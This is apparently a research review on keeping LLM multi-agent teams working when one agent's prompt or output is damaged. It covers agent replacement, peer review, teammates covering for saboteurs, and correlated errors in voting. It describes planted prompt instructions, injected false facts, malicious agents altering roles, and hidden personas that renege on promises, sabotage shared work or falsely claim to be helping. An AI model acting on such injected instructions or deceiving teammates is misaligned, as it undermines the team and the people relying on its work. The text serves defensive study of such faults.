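Checking messages recovered about half of the performance lost to corrupted outputs, but none of the performance lost to damaged prompts. The two-point loss under prompt chaos is well within the variation between trials. The Inspector looks for deliberate errors, so a message checker with better criteria might recover more.

On GUI development, MA-Mesh scored between 52.9% and 59.7% when the researchers tested the three kinds of prompt damage separately, and 65.3% when they mixed all three. Shuffling lowered its scores most on both software benchmarks.

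### Why feedback alone was not enough

The stronger evidence for replacement comes from removing parts of MA-Mesh. The table shows the results on web development.

| Version | No fault | Prompt chaos | Found | Output corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MA-Mesh | 59.7 | 53.1 | 94% | 54.1 |
| No replacement | 52.5 | 14.8 | 93% | 7.0 |
| No peer review | 49.9 | 3.1 | 0% | 9.8 |
| Neither | 46.1 | 1.6 | 0% | 8.9 |

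Without replacement, the proxies still found 93% of the agents with damaged prompts and gave them feedback, but the team scored 38 points lower, so detection and feedback were not enough. Removing replacement had a smaller effect on GPQA-Diamond, where the score under prompt chaos fell from 62.5% to 53.0%. The agents mostly debated on that benchmark, so a team could reach the answer through an unaffected member.

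Replacement mattered just as much when agents had sound prompts but their outputs were corrupted. The corruption may have damaged each revision until a new agent took over. If so, the experiment overstates the benefit of replacement, because the injected fault did not affect the new agent, whereas a real fault might. For example, if the software that assembles prompts drops the second line of every specification, the new coder's prompt will lack that line too.

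Restarting an agent works when it has crashed, but not when its prompt is at fault. When agents were terminated at random, restarting them scored 46.0% on web development, compared with 54.0% for MA-Mesh. Lee and colleagues then planted an instruction that made an agent repeat itself until it ran out of time. Restarting scored 13.4%, because the agent read the same instruction again, while MA-Mesh scored 57.5%.

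A substitute agent also gets a second attempt at the task, so it could succeed by luck, but luck repaired few failures in Luan, Yu and colleagues' *Repair or Resample?* (2026). Rerunning 536 failed tasks from the start, up to three times each, fixed at most 6.9% of them, even when a critic commented on the failed answer. The researchers then replayed each run from its log up to a suspicious step, corrected that step, and let the agents continue. This fixed 20.1% in a single attempt.

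Feedback may do less than a fresh start partly because the wrong draft stays in the agent's prompt. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models hard problems, either alone or with an incorrect solution to verify first. With the incorrect solution, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on ten problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 51.9% to 17.5%, while GPT-5's barely changed, from 88.8% to 88.1%. Open-weight models still lost accuracy on most benchmarks when explicitly told that the solution was wrong. In an arithmetic puzzle, their new solutions were closer in structure to the incorrect one than solutions written from scratch were.

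*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a similar effect in long tasks, where models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Larger models showed it too, but Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not. A clean history may therefore matter less with strong reasoning models, though they still need a prompt with the right instructions.

### What the new agent needs to know

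Resetting the conversation doesn't undo the old agent's work. If the first coder has saved its function in the team's shared folder, the function is still there when the second coder starts.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents after they had saved a wrong value and let another model continue. The new model got 66% of the next few items right when a note named the mistake and gave the correct value, compared with 51% when the note was uninformative. In a second comparison, the researchers rewrote the history so that the old agent appeared to have already saved the correct value. This showed the new agent the correct value but made the job look done, and the share of correct items fell from 50% to 44%.

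A new coder may therefore do best if it gets a short, truthful note about the faulty file but not the old coder's reasoning. No experiment has tested this combination in a team, and the note helps only if someone has identified the error.

The team can also keep the agent and repair its prompt. The simplest repair is to restore a saved copy, as Yu and colleagues did with role prompts, but this doesn't help if the original was wrong. *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Prompt Optimization* (2026) has an LLM rewrite the role prompt using a summary of the agent's failures, with an instruction not to assume the original is correct. *PropGuard* (2026) cleans whichever part of the agent's state is contaminated, such as its memory or a tool result, then generates a new response for the rest of the team to use.

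### When to replace an agent

Even a healthy agent sometimes fails a review. Judging by the reported detection scores for prompt chaos, about two thirds of the agents that MA-Mesh flagged on GUI development were actually affected, and slightly under half on GAIA. False alarms require extra calls but may do little other harm. On web development without any fault, MA-Mesh scored seven points higher with replacement than without it.

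*MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of MA-Mesh, which discards an agent's record after each request. Peers score every output, and the system averages how far an agent's last eight scores fell below those of healthy neighbours doing the same kind of work. An agent that stays well below its neighbours loses its tasks. It then gets a trial task about every ten tasks and can return if it scores well. Until the record is long enough for a decision, reviewers rewrite outputs that score badly. In an audit, these rewrites corrected 15 of 32 wrong answers and made one of 32 correct answers wrong.

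The researchers degraded two agents in each team of six by switching them to a much weaker model. They did not damage any prompts, although they list corrupted context as one possible cause of such a decline. MeshHeal took an average of 8 tasks to exclude one agent and 12 to exclude the other, and about 45 tasks to readmit each after it recovered. With one pair of models, a fixed pass mark excluded all four healthy agents, while comparing agents with their peers excluded none. The method needs several agents with the same skill, so it would not work for a shop team with a single coder.

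### Costs and stronger models

If MA-Mesh allows two rounds of feedback and one replacement, a single request can take six agent calls and four rounds of review, though the average is much lower. A software task cost $0.17 and took 4.5 minutes with MA-Mesh, compared with $0.20 and 8.3 minutes with the Challenger and Inspector. MA-Mesh's checks used 128,000 tokens per task, while the Challenger and Inspector's used about 356,000. MA-Mesh was faster partly because its agents often worked in parallel. Allowing a second replacement raised the web development score by less than a point and increased the cost by two thirds.

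The main results come from gpt-4.1-mini, which is far behind current models. Lee and colleagues also tried stronger reviewers on GUI development under prompt chaos, while the agents doing the work stayed on gpt-4.1-mini:

| Model in the proxies | Score | Found | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 65.3 | 84% | $0.19 |
| gemini-3-flash | 69.5 | 71% | $0.37 |
| o4-mini | 71.6 | 91% | $0.62 |
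| gpt-5.4 | 75.3 | 100% | $1.62 |

With gpt-5.4 as the reviewer, the team performed as well as MA-Mesh had when no fault was present, but at almost nine times the cost. When the researchers upgraded the working agents instead, the score rose to 78.9% with o4-mini and 73.6% with gemini-3-flash. They did not report how those agents performed without MA-Mesh, so the gain may come from the models alone.

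How much replacement would help today's models probably depends on the damage. A strong model may work out a scrambled instruction from the rest of its context, which leaves less to repair. But when the damage reads as a valid instruction, a stronger model may follow it more faithfully, as GPT-5 did when its prompt told it to trust a teammate unconditionally. MA-Mesh did well against such attacks with gpt-4.1-mini, scoring 45 points more on average than the Challenger and Inspector when a malicious agent altered role descriptions, task prompts or outputs. It found more than 90% of the agents with altered roles, but on GUI development it found only about half of those with altered task prompts, whose work looked plausible but contained targeted errors.

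### When the criteria are wrong

The orchestrator writes the role descriptions and the review criteria, so its mistakes can affect both. If it leaves cancelled orders out of the tester's criteria, the tester's proxy may approve the function that returns 30, and no agent is replaced.

LLMs often write incomplete criteria. *RubricBench* (2026) compares model-written criteria with human-written ones. The best method, which started from human-written guidelines, recovered 53.8% of the human criteria. For one impossible request, a model's checklist penalized a correct refusal for containing no code and rewarded an invented solution. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples of wrong answers that pass because a criterion is missing or too vague. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), reports that human criteria made LLM judges 27% more accurate on average in a set of hard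 comparisons, and that poor criteria can be worse than none. A person could review MA-Mesh's criteria before the run starts, since the orchestrator writes them in advance.

A proxy with a damaged prompt could approve everything, or reject good work until the meta-agent replaces a healthy agent. Lee and colleagues assume that the proxies and the meta-agent keep running, and leave other safeguards to handle their failures.

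Manager agents sometimes make errors even without deliberate interference. In ten of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, a manager gave its team a garbled task description or the wrong task. Replacing a team member would not have helped, because the manager would have given the replacement the same description.

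## Teammates who work around a faulty agent

MA-Mesh has a meta-agent that can write a new prompt and start a new coder. A team without a meta-agent can't replace a coder that won't change its function, so the other agents can only compensate by redoing its work, covering part of its role or ignoring its output. For example, an agent that writes the sales report could ignore the coder's average and calculate one from the orders. The shop then gets the right figure each time, although the line is still missing from the coder's prompt.

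### Covering for a teammate without instructions

Agents seldom work around a faulty teammate unprompted, even when the failure is obvious. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026), seven LLMs planned a food-delivery app in a group chat. The eighth member, DeepSeek R1, posted an error notice on every turn because the hosting company had withdrawn it. The prompts contained only the agents' names. Over 21 runs, the other agents reacted to the failure 13 times, all within six of the runs. In eight cases, an agent only remarked on the absence. In three, an agent shared out the missing member's tasks, and in two, an agent took them over.

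El Kandoussi didn't assess the resulting plans, so it's unclear whether the takeovers helped. No agent had an assigned role, so there was little specific work to take over. But the low rate of takeovers fits the records in *MASIF*, where teammates without a managing role compensated for only 1.4% of errors.

### Four cooks, one with a hidden persona

In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) studied teams that could not remove or repair a faulty member. They adapted Overcooked for four agents running on GPT-5.4 mini. Player 1 fetches onions, Player 2 fetches tomatoes, Player 3 slices them and fills the pots, and Player 4 cooks and serves. A soup needs both vegetables, and the team has 180 seconds to serve as many soups as it can.

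One LLM call picks an agent's next target, and ordinary code moves the agent there. A separate call writes the agent's chat messages. When the software detects a sign of trouble, such as a stalled pot, it gives an agent a turn to speak but doesn't tell it what is wrong.

In three quarters of the games, Heo and colleagues added a hidden persona to Player 2's prompt. It came in three variants:

- The Reneger agrees to a task in chat and then does a different one.
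- The Misallocator does its own job but also takes over its teammates' steps.
- The Disruptor puts ingredients and soups on random empty tables instead of where the team needs them next.

Each faulty version of Player 2 misbehaved in about 30% of the relevant steps. Chat messages could not change what Player 2 did, so any recovery had to come from its three teammates. The full experiment covered three kitchen layouts, four versions of Player 2 (including one without a fault) and two monitoring prompts for its teammates, with 30 games for each combination, or 720 in all.

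The table shows results with the milder monitoring prompt. "Noticed" is the average point, out of 250 actions, at which a teammate first mentioned a problem. The last three columns give the share of games with at least one message that named Player 2, the share with one that also described what was wrong, and the share with one that did both and gave an instruction.

| Player 2 | Soups served | Noticed | Name | Name and diagnosis | Name, diagnosis and instruction |
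|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 7.4 | | | | |
| Reneger | 6.0 | 47 | 90% | 61% | 12% |
| Misallocator | 6.3 | 42 | 88% | 54% | 20% |
| Disruptor | 4.7 | 77 | 97% | 31% | 13% |

Teams named the Disruptor most often, but it did the most damage. The rate of serving clearly rose after detection only in games with a Reneger. The gain was smaller and less stable with a Misallocator, and with a Disruptor its confidence interval included zero. Heo and colleagues conclude that a team recovers when a single message both names the faulty agent and diagnoses the problem, because the others learn from the diagnosis how to reorganize.

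A Reneger is easy to diagnose because a teammate only has to compare its promise with what happens next. One agent told Player 2 that "the tomatoes are already in the pot" and went off to serve. In 48.3% of the corrections in these games, the speaker changed its own plan in this way instead of directing Player 2. An instruction would have been useless because Player 2 wasn't going to follow it. These changes of plan explain how teams with a Reneger could recover although so few of their messages contained a name, a diagnosis and an instruction together.

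The Misallocator looked productive, and when challenged, it replied that it was helping. Its teammates first adjusted their own roles and only later told it which pot to handle. The Disruptor's effects appear far from their cause. An agent waiting for tomato slices can see that none have arrived but may not know that Player 2 left them on a distant table several steps earlier. In 64 of the 90 games, agents made the same request at least twice without adding new information.

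Heo and colleagues also report the average number of soups for the games that reached each stage. From these averages one can work out how teams did when they named Player 2 but never gave a diagnosis:

| Player 2 | Name only | Name and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Reneger | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Misallocator | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Disruptor | 4.6 | 5.0 |

Games with a diagnosis went better in all three conditions, but this doesn't prove that the diagnosis was the reason. Agents may also find it easier to describe what is happening when a kitchen is running well. The differences are small for the Misallocator and the Disruptor, and the experiment never varied the diagnosis while keeping the rest of the game the same.

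The ranking of the faults is better supported, because teammates also took longest to notice the Disruptor and lost the most soups to it with four other models, including Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen3.5 model. In a small pilot, Heo and colleagues gave the Disruptor persona to Player 3 or Player 4 instead. Teammates then needed 138 actions to notice it in Player 3 and 118 in Player 4, apparently because those two players normally help with other jobs early in the game.

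### The cost of vigilance

If teams fail because they don't diagnose the fault, a prompt that requires a diagnosis might help. The milder of two prompts asked agents to point out a bottleneck and ask the relevant player to deal with it. The stronger one told them to name the player responsible, describe the problem and give one corrective instruction. The table shows the average number of soups with each prompt.

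| Player 2 | Milder prompt | Stronger prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Reneger | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Misallocator | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Disruptor | 2.7 | 4.8 |

The stronger prompt helped against the two faults that are harder to identify, but healthy teams served 37.5% fewer soups with it. Their agents mistook ordinary delays for a teammate's failure and issued unnecessary corrections. Each correction interrupted both the agent that wrote it and the one that had to respond, though the delay would often have cleared up by itself.

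Suppose a share p of a team's games include a Disruptor and the rest are healthy. The stronger prompt pays off if:

p × (4.8 − 2.7) > (1 − p) × (8.0 − 5.0)

This requires p to be above about 59%. Few developers would run a team that was faulty more than half the time, so on these figures the prompt should stay off until there is some other sign of a fault. The exact threshold is uncertain because the averages come from 30 pairs of games per condition, and some differ greatly from the earlier table's averages for the same conditions, such as 2.7 and 4.7 soups for the Disruptor.

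The Challenger, which also made every agent look for a saboteur, lowered a healthy programming team's score by only 1.6 points. The difference is probably due to time pressure. A programmer can judge a message before starting work and lose only tokens, whereas a cook who stops to argue leaves a pot unattended. Heo and colleagues suggest watching for trends instead, such as a fall in the number of soups per minute, but they didn't test this.

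### Programming around a false fact

Agents worked around a colleague's behaviour in the kitchen, and they can also work around a colleague's false beliefs. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Adaptive Robustness with Knowledge Conflicts in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, built programming teams with a project manager, three coders and an executor that ran the code. They gave one coder a false fact about something the reference solution used. In a task to remove duplicates from a list, for example, the false fact was that the right Python function is "distinct()", which doesn't exist, instead of "set()".

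They planted the false facts in three ways. Two methods, ROME and MEND, edit the model's internal parameters. The third, IKE, puts the false fact in the coder's prompt, so only IKE is prompt interference. The teams attempted each of the 164 HumanEval problems five times, and Ju and colleagues measured four things:

- *Completion rate* is the share of attempts that produced a code file.
- *Task success rate* is how often the code gave the right outputs, averaged over all attempts.
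- *Code writing robustness* is the average similarity of the code in each pair of attempts at the same problem. Five attempts make ten pairs.
- *Code decision robustness* is the share of those pairs that ended in the same way, either both correct or both with the same type of error.

The two robustness scores measure consistency, so a team that makes the same mistake every time can score well on them. The task success rate is the one that shows whether a team still did its job:

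| Model | No false fact | In the prompt (IKE) | ROME | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.7% | 31.2% | 29.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.5% | 71.7% | 71.0% | 71.3% |
| InternLM 7B | 5.0% | 3.5% | 5.4% | 3.9% |

A false fact in one coder's prompt barely changed the results for Llama and Qwen. Llama did slightly better, by about four attempts out of 820. InternLM did worse, but it solved very few problems even without the false fact.

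Ju and colleagues call this self-repair, because the teams found solutions that didn't need the disputed function. In one task, a coder had the false fact that Python's method for adding an item to a list is "add()", when it is really "append()". A Qwen team used "append()" in all five attempts without the false fact, but avoided the method in three of five attempts with it. One of those three programs kept only the last four numbers of a sequence and rebuilt that list at every step, so it didn't need to append anything.

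Such detours explain only a small part of the teams' resistance to the false fact. Even without it, 62% of the Qwen teams' programs and 78% of the InternLM teams' programs avoided the knowledge in question. Putting the false fact in the prompt raised these shares by only 1.8 and 5.6 points, so the team's usual solution often didn't depend on the fact. Ju and colleagues never tested the misinformed coder alone, so the results don't show how much of the protection came from its teammates.

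To find the limit, they gave one Llama coder several false facts per task, which blocked more of the alternative routes.

| False facts | Completion, ROME | Success, ROME | Completion, IKE | Success, IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | 29.9% | 98.8% | 31.2% |
| 5 | 96.7% | 29.2% | 98.3% | 30.5% |
| 10 | 62.4% | 28.4% | 97.4% | 29.1% |

With ten ROME edits to the coder's parameters, the team failed to produce any code in more than a third of its attempts. The success rate fell by only 1.5 points, so most of those attempts would probably have failed anyway. With ten false facts in the prompt, the team still finished almost every attempt. The team therefore stops finishing reliably somewhere between five and ten ROME edits, and beyond ten false facts in the prompt, at least with this small model and these short tasks. HumanEval problems usually have several solutions, and a team could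 not work around a fault by switching to another solution if a question had only one route to the answer.

### What teammates need in order to compensate

A team can work around a faulty agent only if another agent can do its work. In MeshHeal, reviewers can rewrite a bad output only if they have the same skills as the agent that produced it. Chen and colleagues switched these rewrites off on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Accuracy fell by 5.6 points when two of the six agents were degraded and by 2.0 points when all six were healthy.

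Agents often have more skills in common than their role descriptions suggest. Chen and colleagues told five models that they were unreliable at certain kinds of task. Four of them still answered between 68% and 83% of those questions correctly, only three to seven percentage points lower than without the statement. The fifth, the small Qwen-2.5-7B, fell from 49% to 22%. A tester running on a capable LLM could therefore probably write the coder's function, even if its role description mentions only testing.

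Teammates also need access to the affected agent's materials, or a way to get them again. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 runs of web-administration tasks in which a tool's result never reached the team. In 82 runs, the agents were still using the tool and later received another table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. When the same loss occurred at the final handover instead, none of the 110 matched runs made another tool call. The fault was in transmission, but a teammate covering for an agent with a damaged prompt would need the data just as much.

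Covering for a faulty teammate also takes time. In *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026), two simulated robots, Alice and Bob, had 30 steps to put three foods in a fridge. When interference affected only Bob, Alice's average number of task actions rose from 16.6 to 22.4 (35%). The pair finished the task in none of five runs, compared with two of five without interference. Five runs per condition are too few to show how much Alice's extra actions helped. A single LLM call chose both robots' actions, so the result is better described as a planner shifting work to Alice than as one robot deciding to help another.

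Studies of human teams suggest that help has drawbacks even when it arrives in time. In *Harmful Help*, Barnes, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2008) found that people who back up a teammate neglect their own work, especially when the workload is evenly shared. Those who receive a lot of help then do less on the next task. In *When does teamwork translate into improved team performance?*, a study of 69 student teams in a computer simulation, backing up a teammate improved results only in the early rounds, and only in teams with a badly distributed workload. Whether LLM agents do less after receiving help is unknown, but helping does take an agent away from its own task, as when Player 3 can't slice onions because it is fetching Player 2's tomatoes.

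More time for discussion can help a team even when its agents already have enough. In Ju and colleagues' experiment, Llama teams with one misinformed coder raised their success rate from 31% to 45% when they had three rounds of discussion instead of one, but the rate fell to 26% when teams had five coders instead of three.

Finally, the team must still be able to undo the error. A cook can move a tomato from the wrong table in a few steps, but a soup cooked with only one vegetable has to be thrown away, and the time spent on it is lost. In the shop, the planner can replace a wrong average in a draft report, but if the shop has already sent the figure to its bank, correcting the function won't undo that. None of these experiments compared reversible with irreversible errors directly, so how much this matters in practice is a guess.

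### Faults that nobody looks for

When teammates compensate for a faulty agent, the fault can be harder to find because the result looks normal. In the Overcooked games, the Reneger's effect on the number of soups was statistically significant in only one of the three kitchens. A developer who counted soups in the other two might conclude that all four agents were working properly. Player 2 would then start the next game with the same persona, and its teammates would have to work around it again.

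The overlap in skills that lets agents compensate for a faulty teammate also makes errors harder to detect. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent may solve a task that should have gone to a specialist, so a correct final answer can hide that the team assigned the task to the wrong agent.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant in everyday use that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. When one component couldn't find a file it needed, it switched to a mode that worked without the file, recorded the switch in a log that nobody read, and ran that way for five days. The automated tests passed throughout because they relied on the same wrong file location. Although the fallback was ordinary software, it hid the fault in the same way a helpful teammate does. Across 22 incidents in this one system, a person looking at the output discovered about 70% of the silent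 failures.

Suppose the tester in the shop team removes cancelled orders before it calls the coder's function, without telling the other agents. Every sales report is correct until someone uses the function in another program without the tester's filter. By then the team may have dozens of functions from the same coder and no record that any of them needed a workaround.

When reviewers in MeshHeal rewrite an agent's output, the low score for the original stays on that agent's record, so repeated rewrites count towards excluding it. This works only if somebody scores the faulty output before replacing it. When the team of agents in Ju and colleagues' study wrote a program that avoided "append()", there was no faulty output to score, and the false fact stayed in the coder's prompt.

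## Voting and the arithmetic of correlated errors

In a vote, several agents do the same job, and the team adopts the most common answer. Unlike in the earlier examples, no teammate has to respond to the affected agent or decide to ignore it. If five coders write the shop's function and only one lacks the line about cancelled orders, the other four outvote it without knowing that its prompt is damaged. But if the line is missing from the request that all five received, they will probably agree on the same wrong function. A vote therefore gives less protection when the agents tend to err together.

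### Five agents with independent errors

Suppose five agents answer a question with two options. Each is right 80% of the time, and one agent's error doesn't make another's more or less likely. The majority is right if at least three agents are. There are ten ways to pick the three that are right, five ways to pick four, and one way to pick all five:

- Exactly three right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.2048
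- Exactly four right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.4096
- All five right: 0.8⁵ = 0.3277

These add up to 0.942, so the majority is right 94.2% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows, but that chance falls with group size if each voter is right less than half the time.

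Now suppose local interference makes one of the five agents always wrong. The majority is right only if at least three of the other four are:

4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.8⁴ = 0.4096 + 0.4096 = 0.819

At 81.9%, the team does barely better than one healthy agent, but far better than the affected agent, which is never right.

### A cause that makes every agent wrong

Suppose instead that all five prompts are open to the same fault, such as a false statement in a common document, and that it makes every agent wrong in 10% of cases. To keep each agent's overall accuracy at 80%, its accuracy in the other 90% of cases, q, has to be higher:

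0.9 × q = 0.8, so q = 8/9, or about 88.9%

When the common cause is absent, the errors are independent, and the same sum as before gives the majority's accuracy:

10 × (8/9)³ × (1/9)² + 5 × (8/9)⁴ × (1/9) + (8/9)⁵ = 0.988

This applies in only 90% of cases, so the majority is right 0.9 × 0.988 = 89.0% of the time. The common cause accounts for 10 percentage points of its 11.0% error rate, and adding agents cannot remove them.

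| Agents | Independent errors | One agent always wrong | Common cause in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.6% | 64.0% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 81.9% | 89.0% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 96.7% | 90.0% |

In a team of five, the agent that is always wrong does more damage than the common cause, because it votes wrongly on every question and the common cause affects only one question in ten. In a team of eleven, the other agents nearly always outvote the one that is always wrong, but the common cause does as much damage as before.

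### Why one correlation figure is not enough

Researchers often describe shared errors by their correlation, ρ, which is 0 if two agents err independently and 1 if they always err together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use it to calculate how often two models accept the same false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂:

chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

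In the common-cause example, any two agents are both wrong in 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² = 11.1% of cases, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. This makes ρ about 0.44. The correlation also weakens cross-checking. A second agent that works out its own answer would disagree with 80% of the first agent's errors under independence, but here it disagrees with only 44%.

Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that in a team of three or more, the correlations between pairs of agents (ρ) do not determine how often all the agents are wrong at once. Take, for example, a second team of five. On 64% of questions, none of its agents errs. On the other 36%, which are hard, each agent errs independently with a probability of 5/9. Its agents are also right 80% of the time, and ρ is again 0.44.

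| | Common-cause team | Hard-question team |
|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 89.0% | 78.3% |
| At least one agent right | 90.0% | 98.1% |
| All five wrong | 10.0% | 1.9% |

Voting makes the hard-question team less accurate than a single member, because most of its agents tend to be wrong on the hard questions. Adding members would lower its accuracy further, towards 64%. But at least one agent nearly always has the right answer, so a tester that could recognize it would be very useful. In about nine in ten of the common-cause team's failed votes, no agent has the right answer for a tester to recognize.

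### Averaging numerical estimates

When agents estimate a number, the team can average their answers. The expected squared error of the average is:

squared error = b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

- *b* is the shared bias, the amount by which the agents are too high or too low on average.
- *σ²* is the variance of one agent's error around that bias.
- *ρ* is the correlation between two agents' errors.
- *n* is the number of agents.

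The formula holds if all agents have the same bias and variance, every pair of agents has the same error correlation, and each estimate counts equally. The part in brackets comes from the variance of an average. The variance of the sum of n errors consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², and averaging divides this total by n².

Suppose five agents forecast the shop's monthly revenue in thousands of euros, with b = 10, σ = 20 and ρ = 0.5. One agent's expected squared error is 100 + 400 = 500. For the average of five, it is 100 + 400 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 340, and it approaches 300 as more agents are added. If their errors were independent, five agents would reach 180, but no team, however large, could get below the squared bias of 100.

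The effective team size is the number of independent agents whose average would have the same variance:

effective team size = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The effective size of the group of five forecasters is 5/3, or about 1.7, and it can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2, however many forecasters are added. This measure ignores bias. It is also only a rough guide to voting, since both teams in the previous table have an effective size of 1.8 but their majorities differ by more than ten points.

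If prompt interference raises one agent's estimate by 50, the average of five agents' estimates rises by 10, and the average of fifty rises by only 1. If it raises every agent's estimate by 50, the average rises by 50 however large the team is.

### How often models make the same mistake

Different models' errors overlap a good deal. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the Helm leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a HuggingFace leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. On Helm the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. On HuggingFace it was 42%, compared with 13%.

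When two models both answered incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on HuggingFace. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on HuggingFace. Two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed more often than two average ones, by 13.5 points on Helm and 5.0 on HuggingFace. Two strong models from different companies are therefore less independent than they might seem.

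The comparison with random picking probably overstates the overlap, since some wrong options are more plausible than others and some answer keys are wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter baseline that accounts for each model's tendency to pick certain option letters. GPT-4.1 and a Claude Haiku model chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions they both missed (67%), compared with an expected 31%.

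Accurate models also agree often simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option. The chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. On four-option questions, for example, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9² + 0.1²/3 = 81.3% of answers. If two models with that accuracy agree on 90%, CAPA is (0.900 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum.

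Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. CAPA, which measures how much models' errors overlap beyond chance, rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Errors overlapped only slightly more on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend, and the researchers did not establish what does.

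### Measurements on models from 2026

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could score above 94.8%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of LLMs predicted that all 67 would fail on only about 2% of the problems. The excess is consistent with a common cause, although 17 problems are few and the automatic grading may have rejected some correct answers.

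The models were more likely to all fail on the same question when they had no answer options to choose from. On multiple-choice science questions from GPQA-Diamond, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and asked for free answers, all the models failed on 10 of them (12.7%). With only four options, at least one model in a large pool is likely to pick the right one, if only by guessing. Agents that write code or plans don't choose from a list of options, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often a whole team fails.

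In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which gives an effective team size of 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%.

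Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The label counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of these errors are debatable. But the effective team size was still only 2.7 on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed.

Errors in numerical forecasts can be even more strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models.

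Reasoning before answering makes models more accurate, but their errors remain correlated. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, drawing eight answers to each problem. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on competition mathematics, the probability of a match rose from 30% to 49%. Wrong answers that match are harder to outvote than wrong answers that differ, because differing answers split the vote.

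But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were correct, from 37% to 14% on average. On the main mathematics benchmark, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and voting among eight answers instead of using one removed about a quarter of the remaining errors whether reasoning was on or off.

### When one correct agent is enough

Whether a larger team helps also depends on how it combines its answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) uses two terms from the psychologist Ivan Steiner. In a disjunctive task, the group succeeds if at least one member is correct and the group recognizes the correct answer. In a compensatory task, the group averages its members' estimates and relies on their errors cancelling out.

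The experiments used 13 open-weight models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, in teams of up to 30 copies of the same model. The disjunctive tasks were mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The compensatory task was RealFP, a set of 529 Fermi problems, which require rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. An estimate counted as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the reference answer. The table gives the average percentage correct.

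| Task | One agent | Vote or average of 30 | At least one of 30 right | 30 agents after two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 34.3 | 34.3 | 54.4 | 60.9 |
| GSM-Hard (larger numbers) | 18.0 | 19.1 | 28.9 | 33.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 29.7 | 32.1 | 47.1 | 39.1 |
| MMLU-Hard (academic subjects) | 52.4 | 52.9 | 67.7 | 54.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 83.1 | 83.7 | 88.4 | 84.5 |
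| RealFP (Fermi problems) | 31.6 | 33.4 | 57.3 | 34.0 |

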